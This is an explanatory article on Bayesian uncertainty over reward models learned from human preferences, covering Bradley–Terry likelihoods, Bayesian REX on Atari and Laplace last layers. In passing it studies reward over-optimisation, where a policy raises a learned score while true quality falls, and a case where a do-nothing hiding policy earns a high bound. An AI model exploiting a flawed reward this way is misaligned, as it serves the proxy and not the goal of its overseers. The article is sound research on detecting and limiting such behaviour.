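# Bayesian posteriors over reward functions learned from preferences

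## What is a posterior over a learned reward?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a written answer. To train it, engineers have a person pick the better of two behaviours, then adjust the network's weights until the chosen behaviour tends to score higher. A robot controller, a game-playing agent or a language model then learns to produce behaviour that scores well. This approach suits tasks where people can easily recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it.

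A Bayesian posterior over a learned reward is a probability distribution over possible reward functions, with more weight on those that better fit the preference comparisons. The usual reward model returns one score and doesn't indicate how well the comparisons support it. With a posterior, the less the comparisons determine a score, the more the probable reward functions differ on it. The size of that difference can be used to flag uncertain scores or choose the next comparison to ask for.

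### From comparisons to a score

Most later work on control tasks follows the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Each clip is a segment of a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions that an agent passes through. The reward model scores every step, and the clip's score is the sum. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human answers were enough for most of the tasks.

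For language models, the annotator compares two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design, in which the reward model starts as a copy of the language model with a linear layer on top that outputs a single number for the whole text.

Both settings need a rule that connects scores to answers, and nearly all work uses the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of two behaviours, the annotator prefers A with probability

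$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two options have equal rewards, the annotator is equally likely to choose either. The probability of choosing the one with the higher reward rises to 0.73 when the gap is 1 and 0.95 when it is 3. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly this logistic curve. People also make mistakes on easy questions, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the answer is random, however large the gap.

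Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the sum over all pairs of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$. This selects the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward function under which the recorded preferences are most probable.

The fitted reward then has two main uses, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy (the rule by which the agent picks actions or words) to raise its expected score. For language models, the objective usually also subtracts a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the original model's. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

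### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

Write $\theta$ for the reward model's parameters and $D$ for the set of comparisons. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which reward functions seem plausible before anyone answers a question. The likelihood multiplies the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the answers actually received, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta)\prod_i \sigma\big(r_\theta(w_i) - r_\theta(l_i)\big)}{p(D)},$$

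where $w_i$ and $l_i$ are the winner and loser of comparison $i$, and $p(D)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict a new comparison, one averages over the posterior instead of betting on a single reward function:

$$P(A \succ B \mid D) = \int \sigma\big(r_\theta(A) - r_\theta(B)\big)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

As a toy example, suppose the reward gap between A and B can only be −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely beforehand, and A wins all three comparisons.

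| Gap, A minus B | Prior | Chance that A wins once | Chance of three wins | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.391 | 0.73 |

Each posterior entry is the chance of three wins divided by that column's total, 0.535, because the equal priors cancel. The bottom row contains 0.73 twice by coincidence. The predictive probability that A wins a fourth time is 0.04 × 0.27 + 0.23 × 0.50 + 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.66.

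Maximum likelihood with no restriction on the gap instead predicts a fourth win with probability 1. The likelihood of three wins is $\sigma(\text{gap})^3$, which keeps rising as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Practitioners rarely see infinite estimates because they stop training early or penalise large weights. A squared penalty on the weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, so training with one gives the MAP estimate, the parameter setting with the highest posterior probability. With a standard normal prior on the gap, the MAP estimate after three wins out of three is about 0.88.

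That estimate is sensible, but it doesn't reflect how little evidence supports it. The MAP estimate would also be 0.88 after 7,068 wins in 10,000 comparisons. The posterior's standard deviation is roughly 0.8 after the three comparisons and 0.02 after the ten thousand, but a reward model that outputs only its best estimate gives the same score in both cases.

### Ignorance and noise

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the reward function itself, which more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the answers, which would remain even if the reward function were plain to see. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods for reward models, uses a standard identity to separate them. Let $Y$ be 1 if A wins and 0 otherwise, and let $p_\theta$ be the chance of a win under parameters $\theta$. Then

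$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

In the toy case, the total variance of the fourth answer is 0.224, of which 0.015 is epistemic and 0.209 aleatoric. Before any answers came in, the epistemic part was 0.036. If the gap really is 1, further questions will drive the epistemic part to zero, while the aleatoric part will settle at 0.197. So a predicted probability near one half can mean either that thousands of answers have shown two behaviours to be equally good or that nobody has asked about them.

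Under the Bradley–Terry model each behaviour has one definite reward, and all the randomness sits in the answer. Any spread in the reward is therefore epistemic. A different family of reward models outputs a mean and a variance for every response, which looks like a posterior and is easily taken for one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, work with such a model in order to represent annotators who disagree. The reward of a response is a draw from a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, and A beats B with probability

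$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ flattens the prediction towards one half.

The variance here describes how much the judgements scatter around the mean. Unlimited data would bring $s$ to its true value, which need not be zero. According to *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), training a model of this type on ordinary preference pairs lowers the variance for training pairs that the mean ranks correctly and raises it for those it ranks incorrectly. But for a response unlike any in the training set, the variance is extrapolated, as the mean is, and no term in the loss forces it to be large. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) treats the predicted variance as aleatoric uncertainty and trains several mean-variance models, using their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

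### What comparisons cannot fix

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no probability. For language models, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the two responses being compared answer the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective.

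*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that, in control tasks, unlimited comparisons of whole state sequences determine each sequence's total reward up to one additive constant, which again does not affect the optimal policy. If the clips being compared are all the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the comparisons unchanged. In a task whose episodes can end early, that constant would reward or punish the agent just for continuing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that sufficiently varied comparisons, including ones between a single step and an empty trajectory, remove this ambiguity.

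The additive constants that comparisons leave undetermined matter to anyone who reads a variance off a reward model. Suppose $r_A$ and $r_B$ have independent normal priors with variance 1. Their sum and difference are then independent, and comparing A with B gives information only about the difference. After a million comparisons, the variance of the difference is close to 0, but the variance of $r_A$ is still about 0.5 and can't fall below that. The remaining variance comes from the prior on the sum, which the comparisons don't change. It cancels when one computes the variance of the difference, because the covariance between the two rewards is also about 0.5.

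Networks trained in practice show something similar. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) measures how much ten reward models trained under identical conditions disagree when scoring responses from 1 to 20. The median variance of the preferred response's score ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts. The mean variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores was 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts. The variance of the preferred response's score is larger partly because each model has its own offset, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

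Preferences don't determine the zero point of a learned reward, and researchers handle this in several ways. Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation. *RewardUQ* adds a loss term that pulls scores towards zero, because arbitrary constants in each model's scores would otherwise inflate the standard deviation across an ensemble. It is safer to report the variance of the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. A method that penalises the variance of a single response's reward depends on a choice of zero point, whether or not that choice is stated.

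The scale of a learned reward usually depends on how noisy the annotators are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, include the noise level explicitly. If $\tau$ is that level, the preference probability in the notation used here is $\sigma((r_A - r_B)/\tau)$. Doubling both $\tau$ and all the rewards leaves this probability unchanged. Most reward models set $\tau = 1$, so they measure reward in units of annotator noise. A true gap of 1 is then learned as 2 if the annotators are careful ($\tau = 0.5$) and as 0.5 if they are careless ($\tau = 2$). Kaufmann and colleagues note that the data cannot identify the noise level without a calibration reward for comparison.

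Noise in the comparisons also makes the sizes of reward differences measurable. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise of a known level determine these sizes, whereas a perfectly consistent annotator's comparisons determine only the order of the rewards, which any positive rescaling preserves. Mean-variance models don't fix the noise level, and Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number therefore leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. They resolve this by adding labels that record whether a response clears each of two quality thresholds.

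Variance grows with the square of the scale, so a reward model whose scores are twice as large has four times the variance without being any less certain. Raw variances from two reward models are therefore not comparable. The models can instead be compared by their predicted preference probabilities, or by their variances after dividing each by the squared spread of that model's scores.

### Why uncertainty matters far from the data

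Reward over-optimisation means optimising a learned reward so far that true quality falls while the learned score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. As they optimised against the proxies, the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ under best-of-n sampling, which peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ under reinforcement learning. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000.

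*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) connects this to the infinite gap above with a small example. There are three options, with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of option 1 with option 2, but only one of option 1 with option 3. Option 3 wins that one comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood puts its reward infinitely far above the others, and a policy that maximises the learned reward always picks it and earns a true reward of 0.

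A posterior reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With the three-valued prior of the toy case, one win for option 3 gives a probability of 0.49 that its reward is 1 higher than option 1's, 0.33 that the two are equal, and 0.18 that it is 1 lower. Option 3's expected reward is still 0.31 higher. Only a cautious rule, such as ranking options by the low end of their plausible rewards, puts option 1 first again. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) argues for such pessimism in general, because optimisation carries the policy into regions unlike the training data, and an ordinary scalar reward model gives no uncertainty estimate that could flag them.

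Not every error in a reward model makes the true reward fall under optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy off by a constant still ranks all outputs correctly, so best-of-n sampling loses nothing. Gao and colleagues show that adding independent Gaussian error to a normally distributed true reward makes the gains smaller than the proxy predicts but never reverses them. The declines they observed must therefore involve another kind of error, plausibly one that grows with distance from the data.

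The amount of data limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad and colleagues derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, and they confirm this with proxies trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. Doubling the useful $K$ therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons. A posterior could give a separate limit for each response instead of this single limit for the whole policy.

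The spread of the posterior can reveal errors in the learned reward only if more comparisons would correct them. If annotators consistently favour long answers, the posterior will concentrate on reward functions that do the same, and its spread will be small even where this bias makes the reward wrong.

### Approximating the posterior

The toy posterior needed three multiplications. With three possible values for each of 100 weights, there would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ settings to score, and reward models built on language models have hundreds of millions or billions of weights. The posterior has no closed formula either, because a Gaussian prior times a product of logistic terms has no simple integral, even for a single weight. Fitting a Gaussian to the full network is also impractical, because the matrix of second derivatives for a billion weights would have $10^{18}$ entries. Every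 practical method therefore limits the uncertainty to part of the network or replaces the posterior with something easier to compute.

- Sampling a last layer freezes the network's features and draws many settings of the final linear weights, in proportion to their posterior probability.
- A Laplace approximation on the last layer puts a Gaussian around the MAP estimate of those final weights, with a covariance taken from the curvature of the log-posterior there.
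- A Laplace approximation on LoRA adapters builds such a Gaussian over small low-rank changes to the weight matrices inside a large model, whose original weights stay frozen.
- Filtering in a parameter subspace lets the weights vary in only a few directions and updates a Gaussian over those directions after each new answer.
- MC dropout switches random units off at prediction time and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty.
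- An ensemble consists of several reward models trained separately, whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty.
- An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input that selects one plausible reward function, so that scoring many responses under the same sampled function is cheap.

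## How does Bayesian reward extrapolation learn rewards from ranked play?

Bayesian reward extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, samples the weights in the last layer of a reward model. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* for agents that learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or program performing the task. It learns from comparisons between whole demonstrations, so it can use bad play as well as good.

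### The planning problem in earlier methods

Earlier Bayesian methods learned from the demonstrator's individual actions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated each action as evidence about the reward that the demonstrator was trying to maximise. Let $Q^*_R(s,a)$ be the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible under the reward function $R$. Under their model, the demonstrator in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

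$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,b)\big)},$$

where $b$ runs over all available actions. The likelihood of a reward function is the product of these probabilities over all the recorded actions. The demonstrator picks better actions more often, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

The recordings don't contain the values $Q^*_R$. Finding them requires working out the best way to act under $R$. This is a full planning problem, and a sampler must solve a new one for every reward function it tries. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the work by changing the reward in small steps and starting each new plan from the previous one. Their algorithm still needs a finite list of states and a model of how actions lead from one state to another. They tested it on problems with up to 1,000 states.

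An Atari game has far too many possible screens for this. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single posterior sample would take more than 10 hours of reinforcement learning on a GPU. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

They avoided the planning by changing the data. Suppose there are $m$ demonstrations $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$ and a set $\mathcal{P}$ of pairs $(i,j)$ in which $\tau_j$ is the better one. The Bradley–Terry likelihood is

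$$P(\mathcal{P} \mid R) = \prod_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{P}} \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(\tau_j) - R(\tau_i)]\big), \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} R(s).$$

Evaluating this likelihood for a new reward function only requires adding up rewards over stored frames. Some of the same researchers had used it in 2019 for T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which finds a single reward function by maximum likelihood. "Extrapolation" refers to the hope that a reward function that explains why some demonstrations rank above others will also lead an agent to play better than the best of them.

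### From screen images to 64 features

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent at different stages of its training. They ranked the demonstrations by true game score, which gives 66 pairs. They masked the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the reward model couldn't use them.

The reward model takes four consecutive greyscale frames as its input. Convolutional layers followed by two ordinary layers turn these into a vector $\phi(s)$ of 64 features. With only 66 comparisons, the network could easily learn features that fit the ranking by accident. Pre-training therefore combines the ranking loss with four self-supervised tasks, whose correct answers come from the recordings themselves:

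- Inverse dynamics: predict which action the player took between two consecutive states.
- Forward dynamics: predict what comes next from the current features and the action.
- Temporal distance: predict how many steps separate two states of the same demonstration.
- Autoencoding: reconstruct the frames from the features.

The tasks favour different kinds of information. A network can infer the player's action just by tracking the player's own piece, whereas predicting temporal distance requires features that change as the game progresses. Every task except the autoencoder has only one linear layer on top of the features, which encourages the network to store information in a form that a linear reward can use.

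After pre-training, the features stay frozen, and the reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$ with 64 weights $w$. The return of a demonstration is then

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} w \cdot \phi(s) = w \cdot \Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s).$$

The vector $\Phi_\tau$ doesn't depend on $w$, so the program computes it once per demonstration and stores it. The sampler then runs without the frames or the network.

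Let $m$ be the number of demonstrations, $T$ the length of each, $k$ the number of features, $N$ the number of weight vectors tried, and $C$ the computing time for one pass through the network. Caching the sums reduces the total time from order $mTNC$ to order $mTC + mkN$. If the 12 demonstrations lasted 1,000 steps each, trying 100,000 weight vectors would take 1.2 billion network passes without caching. With caching, it would take 12,000 passes and about 77 million multiplications. Brown and colleagues report drawing 100,000 samples from 66 preferences in about 5 minutes on a laptop, without using its GPU. That time excludes pre-training the features and training a policy on the learned reward, both of which they did on a GPU.

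### Sampling the weights

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a long sequence of weight vectors, each a small random change from the one before. In the long run, the sequence visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Bayesian REX uses a simple version:

1. Start from a random $w$ of length 1.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005 to each weight and rescale the result to length 1. Call this proposal $w'$.
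3. Divide the prior times likelihood of $w'$ by the prior times likelihood of $w$.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the ratio, move to $w'$. Otherwise stay at $w$ and record it again.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The constant $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule cancels in the ratio, so the sampler never has to compute it.

Here is one step with invented numbers and only two features. Three demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, have feature sums (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1), and $\beta = 1$.

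| | Current $w$ = (0.6, 0.8) | Proposed $w'$ = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the worst | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Return of the middle one | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Return of the best | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Chance that middle beats worst | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Chance that best beats worst | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Chance that best beats middle | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood (product of the three chances) | 0.148 | 0.309 |

With equal priors, the ratio is 2.1, so the chain is certain to accept the move to $w'$. The ratio for moving back to $w$ is 0.48, so the chain would accept that move 48% of the time. Because the chain sometimes accepts a worse weight vector, it explores the whole posterior instead of climbing to the MAP estimate and staying there.

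Rescaling $w$ to length 1 stops the weights from growing without limit, as they can under maximum likelihood. The prior also excludes any $w$ that gives the worst demonstration a negative return, a condition Brown and colleagues added to make the reward easier to optimise with reinforcement learning. This removes half of the possible weight vectors before the comparisons have any effect. Brown and colleagues describe the condition as merely shifting the range of returns, but $w \cdot \phi(s)$ has no constant term that could absorb a shift.

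In the game experiments, the chain ran for 200,000 steps. Discarding the first 5,000 and keeping every 20th step of the rest left about 9,750 samples, which are far from independent. With 64 weights and a step size of 0.005, a chain that accepted every proposal would have a correlation of about 0.9992 between one step and the next. Its 195,000 steps would estimate an average about as precisely as roughly 80 independent draws. For an earlier version of the method, Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, plotted three randomly chosen weights and judged that the chain mixed rapidly. That version made the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, which typically makes the vector about six times shorter, so a step of the same size changed it proportionally more. The plots therefore don't show that the 2020 chain mixes well.

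The five-minute figure also holds only for a single run on a fixed set of comparisons. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested last-layer MCMC on simulated robot and maze tasks where 60 simulated answers arrived one at a time. They had to rerun the chain for more than a thousand steps after each answer, which took 780 minutes in total on average. Their method, which updates a Gaussian after each answer without revisiting old data, took 12 minutes. The two methods improved at about the same rate in predicting held-out preferences (p = 0.064 for the difference). A Laplace approximation of the last layer avoids the chain by fitting a Gaussian directly.

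### A lower bound on a policy's return

Because the reward is linear in $w$, so is the expected return of any policy $\pi$:

$$V(\pi) = w \cdot \Phi_\pi, \qquad \Phi_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\Phi_\pi$ contains the policy's expected feature counts, which Brown and colleagues estimate by playing 100 episodes and averaging the feature sums. They then stack the sampled weight vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$, so the product $W\Phi_\pi$ gives the policy's return under every sampled reward function. The 5th percentile of these returns is the 5% lower bound. If the model's assumptions hold, the true return exceeds this bound with posterior probability 95%.

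Suppose the chain from the toy example has produced the five weight vectors below. Policy X has expected feature counts (5, 1), and policy Y has (3, 8).

| Sampled $w$ | Return of X | Return of Y |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | 3.80 | 8.20 |
| (0.80, 0.60) | 4.60 | 7.20 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 5.08 | 5.12 |
| (1.00, 0.00) | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| (0.96, −0.28) | 4.52 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 4.60 | 4.83 |
| Lowest | 3.80 | 0.64 |

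With only five samples, we use the lowest return in place of the 5th percentile. With 9,750 samples, the bound would be about the 488th-lowest return. Y has the higher mean, but X has a much better lower bound because Y's return depends mostly on the second feature, whose weight is positive in some samples and negative in others.

The bound accounts for uncertainty about the reward but not for randomness in the game. Since $\Phi_\pi$ is an average over episodes, a policy that alternates between very good and very bad episodes gets the same bound as a steady one with the same average. The bound's units are also arbitrary, so it can be used to compare policies but can't be read as a game score.

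In the game Beam Rider, four checkpoints of a partly trained agent had average scores of 481, 703, 1,829 and 2,587. Bayesian REX's lower bounds on their performance were 7.9, 11.9, 24.9 and 31.5, which put them in the correct order. The bounds were less reliable when one of the researchers played Space Invaders in several deliberately different styles. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored 0 points but had a lower bound of 39.0, while shooting only the aliens in two columns scored 315 points and had a bound of 25.9. Hiding got the higher bound because that game lasted longer, 938 steps against 728. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three highest-scoring styles also had the three highest bounds. The extreme case of this problem is a policy that does nothing and survives for a very long time, which dropout and ensembles handle differently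 from Bayesian REX.

### Results in gridworlds

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on problems small enough for repeated planning. They generated 100 random 6-by-6 gridworlds, in which an agent moves between squares and the reward depends on four known features. For each method, they computed the best policy for the posterior's mean reward. The table gives the average policy loss, meaning how far that policy's true return fell below the best possible.

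| Method and data | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning, optimal play | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal play | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, random play | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random play | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

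Bayesian REX does worse than inverse reinforcement learning when all the demonstrations are optimal. Optimal demonstrations give it no ranking to learn from, so the researchers added random play and labelled it as worse. This ranking helps at first, but the loss stops falling at 0.034, more than five times that of inverse reinforcement learning with 30 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning uses planning, so it can learn from each optimal action about all the alternatives the demonstrator could have taken and didn't.

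The result reverses with random play. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is trying to do well, so it learns the wrong reward from random behaviour, however many demonstrations it gets. Brown and colleagues also tried a variant that accepts both good and bad examples, labelling the top of 20 ranked demonstrations as good and the bottom as bad. Its lowest loss was 0.843, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX. With 20 or more ranked random demonstrations, Bayesian REX did as well as inverse reinforcement learning did with the same number of optimal ones.

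The planning obstacle is smaller now than it was in 2020. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to represent a distribution over the values $Q^*$ directly. The reward then follows in one step, without planning, from

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ the next state. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already used values to make MCMC much cheaper, including in continuous state spaces. The 2026 method learns from raw pixels. From 20 expert demonstrations it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong method without a posterior. In 8-by-8 gridworlds, its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states. For the Atari games, Bajgar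 and colleagues tested how well it predicted held-out expert actions, which doesn't establish that its reward intervals are accurate there. Their method makes inverse reinforcement learning practical for games when expert play is available. It still assumes a demonstrator who mostly chooses good actions, so poor play with a ranking remains a reason to use comparisons.

### Results in five Atari games

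In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues trained policies on two reward functions from each posterior, the mean and the MAP estimate. They used the mean because Ramachandran and Amir had shown that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the highest expected return over the posterior. They mainly compared these policies with T-REX and GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains an agent to visit the same states and take the same actions as the demonstrator. GAIL can't use rankings, so they gave it ten demonstrations comparable to the best of the 12.

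| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean | Bayesian REX, MAP | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

The "mean" and "MAP" labels here follow the paper's main results, but two tables in its appendix give the same scores with the labels swapped. Separate evaluations of the two policies in Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders agree with the labels used here, while a sentence in the appendix about Enduro agrees with the swapped ones. The uncertainty matters most for Enduro, where one reward led to a score more than three times the other's.

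Whichever labels are right, policies trained on either reward outscored the best demonstration in every game, though one did so only barely in Seaquest. With the labels above, the mean reward also led to higher scores than T-REX in three of the five games. This doesn't show that having a posterior improves play, because the methods differed in other ways. T-REX passes its rewards through a sigmoid before reinforcement learning, while Bayesian REX omits the sigmoid because that worked better. The T-REX scores also come from its original publication, which didn't use the self-supervised tasks.

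The choice of features also had a large effect. In Beam Rider, features from the self-supervised tasks alone led to scores of 180 and 144 for the two rewards. Features from the ranking loss alone led to 3,817 and 4,276, and combining the two led to the scores above 5,000 in the table. The combination wasn't best in Space Invaders, where the ranking loss alone led to 1,482 and 1,396. The 2019 version took its features from T-REX's trained networks. Its Beam Rider scores were 879 with the mean reward and 1,843 with the MAP reward, both well below T-REX's. Brown and Niekum also found the posterior less useful for ranking policies in some games, and suspected that the features had overfitted the rankings.

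### What the posterior leaves out

Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the chain mixes rapidly and the preferences are accurate. They also assume a noise level $\beta$. Fixing the length of $w$ at 1 stops the scale of the rewards from adjusting to the noise in the answers, so $\beta$ directly controls how wide the posterior is. The researchers set it to 1 for the games and 50 for the gridworlds. In the toy example, $\beta = 50$ would raise the acceptance ratio from 2.1 to about 22,000, so the chain would almost never return from $w'$ to $w$.

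The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the size of the feature sums, which grow with the length of a game. The two weakest Beam Rider checkpoints had mean predicted returns of 17.1 and 22.7. At $\beta = 1$, this gap means an annotator would put them in the wrong order only 0.4% of the time, so a value of 1 doesn't necessarily allow for much human error. One could put a prior on $\beta$ and sample it together with $w$, but this would require specifying which noise levels are plausible.

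The game experiments didn't test how human error affects the method, because the rankings came from the true scores and all 66 comparisons were therefore correct. The comparisons were also far from independent, since the order of the 12 demonstrations determines all 66. There are about 479 million ways to order 12 items, so a full ranking carries at most 29 bits of information. The likelihood treats the ranking as 66 independent yes-or-no answers, which probably makes the posterior too narrow in the directions that the comparisons constrain.

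However, the comparisons don't constrain $w$ in most directions. They depend on $w$ only through differences between 12 feature sums, which span at most 11 of the 64 dimensions. In the other 53 or more, the spread of the samples comes from the prior and the fixed length of $w$. This spread can be useful, because a policy with unusual feature counts will have very different returns under different samples, and therefore a poor lower bound. But this only works if the frozen network represents what is unusual about the policy. If two behaviours have the same feature sums, every sampled $w$ gives them the same return, even if a person would see at once that one is much worse.

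## How does a Bayesian last layer work in a language-model reward model?

A language-model reward model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, called the embedding. As in Bayesian REX, the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, so researchers can freeze everything before the final weights and put a posterior on those weights alone. The embedding has hundreds or thousands of entries, compared with 64 in Bayesian REX, so instead of running a Markov chain over the weights, researchers usually use a Laplace approximation, which needs only the best-fitting weights and one matrix.

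### Fitting a Gaussian to the final weights

Let $z$ be the embedding and $\theta$ the final weights, so that the reward is $\theta \cdot z$. For comparison $i$, let $\delta_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-$ be the winner's embedding minus the loser's. The prior gives each weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. Apart from a constant, the negative log-posterior is then

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i -\log \sigma(\theta \cdot \delta_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

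This function is convex and has a single minimum, the MAP estimate. Differentiating twice gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$H = \sum_i w_i\, \delta_i \delta_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad w_i = \sigma'(\theta_{\text{MAP}} \cdot \delta_i) = p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the fitted probability of the answer that the annotator gave. Near its minimum, $L$ is roughly quadratic with curvature $H$. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L}$, so it is roughly a Gaussian with mean $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$.

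Each comparison adds information only in the direction of its feature difference. The amount, $w_i$, is largest (1/4) when the model gives the two responses equal rewards. At a reward gap of 3 it is only 0.045, because the annotator would almost always give the same answer whether the true gap were 2.5 or 3.5. The term $\lambda I$ adds a little information in every direction, so $H$ always has an inverse. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) notes that the Hessian of a whole network, by contrast, may be indefinite. In that case the loss curves downwards in some directions and no Gaussian fits.

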